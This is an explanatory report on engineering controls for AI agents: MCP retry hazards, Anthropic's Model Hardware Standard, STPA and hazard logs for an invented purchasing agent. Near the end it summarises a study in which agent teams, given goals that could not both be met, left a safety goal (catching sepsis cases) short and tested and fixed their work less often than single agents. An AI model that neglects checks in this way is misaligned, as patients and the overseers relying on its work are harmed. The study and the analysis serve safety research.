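Under the July version of the protocol, agent software can no longer resume a broken reply stream and must send the request again with a new ID (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A tool provider therefore cannot use that ID to tell a retry from a second purchase. When the agent software closes the stream, the server must treat the request as cancelled and send nothing more about it (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). The server should stop work as soon as practical, but the rule does not require it to undo an order it has already placed.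 If the software closes the stream after 30 seconds and the order goes through after 40, the server must not send the confirmation.

The US National Security Agency's security guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that the protocol does not enforce idempotency. It places the responsibility on the client side, where developers may overlook it. Agent software can attach an identifying key to each order, but only the tool provider can recognise a repeated key and decline to place a second order.

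The protocol also does little to control changes or ensure that records are kept. A server can notify agent software when its list of tools changes, but a change in a tool's behaviour triggers no notice if its name and format stay the same. The protocol's maintainers give developers at least twelve months' warning before removing one of its features, but do not require similar warning from tool providers. The NSA found that many products built on the protocol keep minimal logs or none.

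A standard can include a proper retry rule. Ad Context Protocol's *Module adcp.server.idempotency* documents one in software for agents that trade advertising. The seller's system stores its first response to each request under a key. If the buyer resends the key with the same contents, the system returns the stored response, marked as a repeat. If the contents differ, it reports a conflict. Once a stored response expires, the system no longer recognises its key.

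### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which lets agents operate devices such as microscopes and robotic arms. Fortune (2026) reported that the standard works with any company's model. Each device gets a driver that accepts simple commands to read or set a value, such as a temperature. The driver also produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. According to Strands Agents, an Amazon Web Services project that is adding support for the standard, devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents operate within them by default.

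This is closer to an ICD than a list of tools, because it records physical facts that an agent could not learn from the device's code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. But the device's users supply much of that information, sometimes by answering an agent's questions, and Anthropic's announcement does not specify who should check it. A wrong limit could falsely reassure people, as the Nimrod safety case did when it listed a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

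Anthropic says the standard cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The specialists who did that work by hand had a reason to study both sides of each connection, and a laboratory that no longer needs them may have to arrange that study separately. A reference file might miss physical problems. In an early trial at the biotechnology company Genentech, protein samples foamed, and Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs until researchers explained that the problem was physical.

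Anthropic is still developing safety evaluations with its partners and plans to publish deployment guidance when it releases the standard as open source. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) identifies permissions and monitoring as open questions.

### An invented purchasing agent

In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to restock its shops. One company provides the model, another sells the agent software, and a third runs an ordering service that passes orders to suppliers. The agent places 20,000 orders a month, each worth $4,000. If the software gets no reply within 30 seconds, it sends the order once more. The service treats every request as a new order.

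| Step | Calculation | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that time out | 20,000 × 0.5% | 100 |
| Timed-out orders that the service had already placed | 100 × 60% | 60 |
| Timed-out orders that never went through | 100 − 60 | 40 |
| Value of duplicates, if every retry succeeds | 60 × $4,000 | $240,000 |

The retailer spends $80 million a month through the agent, an average of about $2.7 million a day. The two duplicate orders a day add $8,000, or 0.3%, which could be mistaken for ordinary overstocking. A daily spending cap would have protected the veterinary clinic, but it does not help here because the increase is so small.

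An ordinary trial probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. If each order has a 0.3% chance of producing a duplicate, the chance that 100 test orders produce none is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%. To find the problem reliably, someone has to suspect the hazard and force a timeout.

### Finding the hazard with STPA

The retailer can look for hazards systematically using *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that grew out of Leveson's work. STPA represents a system as a set of controllers, each of which issues commands and depends on feedback about their effects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI because, as Leveson argues about other software, parts of a system can cause losses while working as intended.

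The analyst begins by naming the *losses* to prevent, which the US defence standard would call mishaps, and the hazards that could cause them. For the retailer, the losses are paying for surplus stock and running out of goods. Either can happen if the number of orders at the service differs from the number of purchases the retailer decided to make. The constraint on the system is therefore that each purchase decision produces exactly one order.

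Next, the analyst draws the *control structure*, showing who commands what and what comes back.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's buyer | Sets stock levels and spending limits | Deliveries and invoices, days later |
| Model | Asks the software to place an order | Whatever the software reports |
| Agent software | Sends the order, and repeats it after 30 seconds | A confirmation or silence |
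| Ordering service | Places the order with a supplier | Its own record of orders |

As at the clinic, silence does not show whether an order went through, and the software has no way to ask.

The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The results for the place-order command might look like this.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A controller does not give a command that the situation requires | The software does not resend an order that the service never received |
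| A controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The software resends an order that the service has already placed |
| A controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The software resends an order while the service is still processing it |
| A controller stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it going too long | A weekly repeat order continues after the shops drop the product |

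The first two rows show that if the software never retried, the retailer would avoid 60 duplicates but lose 40 orders, leaving the shops short of $160,000 worth of goods. The retailer therefore needs a control that makes retrying safe.

Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe command. Barrett and colleagues group these causes by where they occur in the control loop.

| Place in the loop | Cause of the duplicate order | Who can change it |
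|---|---|---|
| Controller's rules | The software retries after every timeout | Software vendor |
| Controller's picture of the process | The software treats silence as proof that no order exists | Software vendor |
| Controlled process | The service treats a repeat as a new order | Ordering service |
| Sensors and delays | The confirmation takes more than 30 seconds | Ordering service |

STPA is hard to apply when several firms own the loop, because nobody can complete these tables without knowing how each firm's product behaves. The retailer would have to ask the ordering service what it does with a repeated order, and that question might expose the hazard before the analysis was finished. Barrett and colleagues developed their framework for a simple loop and say it does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or no single controller.

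### The interface control document

The retailer is the integrator, so it drafts the ICD and asks the ordering service and the software vendor to sign it. A customer that spends nearly $1 billion a year has a good chance of getting both signatures. The model provider offers only its standard terms, so the retailer pins the model version and repeats its tests before moving to a new one.

Like NASA's interface requirements, most of the entries come in pairs.

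| Entry | The ordering service | The agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of fields | Reads "quantity" as cases, "price" as US dollars before tax and "deliver by" as the day the goods reach the shop | Sends all three with every order and relies on no defaults |
| Retry rule | Records each order key on arrival, keeps it for 30 days and places at most one order per key; answers a repeat with the original result; rejects a known key with different contents | Uses one key per purchase decision, repeats it unchanged and never retries after 30 days |
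| Permissions | Issues a token that can place and look up orders of up to $10,000 but cannot change addresses or payment details | Keeps the token where the model cannot read it |
| Failure behaviour | Confirms 99.9% of orders within 60 seconds and lets the software look up any order by its key | Waits 60 seconds, looks up the key and retries once if it finds no order; if the result is still unclear, stops and alerts a buyer |
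| Notice of changes | Gives 30 days' written notice of any change that affects these entries | The vendor does the same, including for a change to the waiting time |
| Verification | Provides a test system that can delay or drop messages | The vendor supplies the same version for testing as for live use |
| Logs | Keeps each key, its arrival time and the result for a year | Keeps each key, the time sent and the reply for a year |

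For the retry rule to work, the retailer's stock system should create the key when a shop runs low, before the model acts. If the software made a new key for each of the model's requests, a model that ordered again after a timeout would cause the service to place a second order. The protocol's own request ID would not work as the key either, because it changes with every retry.

The service also has to record the key when the order arrives. If it recorded the key only after processing the order, a retry could arrive while a slow order was still in progress, and the service would find no matching key. The look-up in the failure entry lets the software find an order whose confirmation came too late.

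A named test engineer at the retailer verifies the rule with four tests:

1. Delay a confirmation until the software retries. The service should hold one order.
2. Drop an order before it reaches the service. After the retry, the service should hold one order.
3. Send a used key with a different quantity. The service should reject it.
4. Send two copies of an order at the same moment. The service should place one.

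The engineer runs these tests before launch, after every notified change, and once a month in case somebody makes a change without notice. Anthropic asks its testing partners for a similar check before every evaluation. The retailer also compares the number of purchase decisions with the number of orders each month. This would reveal duplicates from causes nobody had thought to test, and the firms could use the shared key to trace each duplicate through both logs.

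### The hazard log entry

The retailer's hazard log entry for the duplicate orders might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | After a timeout, the service can place a second order for the same purchase |
| Mishap | The retailer pays for stock it does not need |
| What counts as one mishap | All duplicate orders in a calendar month |
| Initial risk | $240,000 every month: Marginal and Frequent, therefore Serious |
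| Interim control | The vendor turns off automatic retries, and a buyer checks each timed-out order before resending it |
| Permanent control | The service places one order per key |
| Owner of the control | Named engineering manager at the ordering service |
| Supporting action | Named developer at the software vendor, to send the keys |
| Verifier | Named test engineer at the retailer |
| Evidence | Results of the four tests and the monthly comparison |
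| Target risk | At most one duplicate a month, worth $4,000: Negligible and Frequent, therefore Medium |
| Acceptor | The retailer's chief operating officer, with the agreement of the head of shops, until the permanent control passes its tests; the head of purchasing afterwards |
| Reopen if | Anyone changes the waiting time, the retry rule or the model version |
| Status | Open |

The interim control takes little work, because a hundred timeouts a month is about five per working day, and one buyer could check those through the service's website.

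The owner works for the ordering service because only that company can change how the service handles a repeated order. The acceptor works for the retailer because the retailer bears the loss. The chief operating officer can also switch off the agent, just as a British duty holder can stop an activity. The verifier does not report to either firm that builds the control. These assignments bind the two suppliers only if their contracts refer to the log, so the retailer should include that reference in the agreement.

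### One order or a month's orders

The log entry rates the initial risk as Serious, but under MIL-STD-882E the same facts can also justify a rating of Low or High, depending on what the retailer counts as one mishap.

| What counts as one mishap | Loss | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One duplicate order | $4,000 | Negligible | Occasional: 3 in 1,000 orders | Low |
| A month's duplicates | $240,000 | Marginal | Frequent: every month | Serious |
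| A year's duplicates | $2.88 million | Critical | Frequent: every year | High |

In a defence programme, the programme manager could accept the risk in the first row, but the risk in the last row would go to the head of acquisition. A manager could therefore avoid a senior decision by counting the loss from one order at a time. Counting losses over a longer period can exaggerate the severity. At $240,000 a month, the total passes $10 million after 42 months, and the loss becomes Catastrophic even though the hazard has not changed.

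A sensible period is the time it would take someone to notice the loss and stop it. That is a month if the retailer compares orders with purchase decisions every month, but a year is more realistic if nobody makes the comparison and the surplus is mistaken for overstocking. The retailer should choose the period before it calculates the risk and use the same one for similar hazards.

The entry should also state whether the figure is the value of the surplus goods or the retailer's net loss. If the retailer could return or resell the duplicates for three-quarters of their price, it would lose $60,000 a month, and the severity would fall to Negligible and the risk to Medium.

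### Does naming one person help?

The log assigns each job to one named person because people who share a duty may each leave it to the others. AI agents can behave similarly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In their main experiment, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect program that treated only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would average $1,445 per patient.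 The agents could not meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one they sacrificed.

The standard team had a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one module. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

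Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the standard team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
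|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. The safety document also helped, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues think it helped by making agents more cautious within their own modules.

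The results were weaker elsewhere. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, a safety lead alone improved the average score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. A lead and a document together improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Differences in checking explained little of that gap. Even in the sepsis experiment, the lead made no difference with Opus 4.1. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the overall differences are causal, but they only observed the checking, so it is less certain how much of the differences it caused.

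This is fairly direct evidence for a retailer that divides its own purchasing among several agents. The retailer could make one agent responsible for checking that the combined orders match what the shops need, and let it hold an order.

The evidence applies only partly to separate firms, because the agents shared a goal, a manager and a set of files, and none of them lost money by helping another. Reid and colleagues point out that conflicting incentives between organisations can cause new failures. For example, the ordering service might profit from duplicate orders if it charges a fee for each one.

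The safety lead's authority is an even bigger difference. In the experiment, the safety lead could repair any module, whereas nobody at the retailer can edit the ordering service's code. An employee with the title of safety lead but no such power would resemble the regional directors who were supposed to review Washington's helicopter charts. To get closer to the experiment's arrangement, the retailer can write a contract that requires the service to correct a failed test by a fixed date, and give its own safety lead the power to suspend ordering until then.
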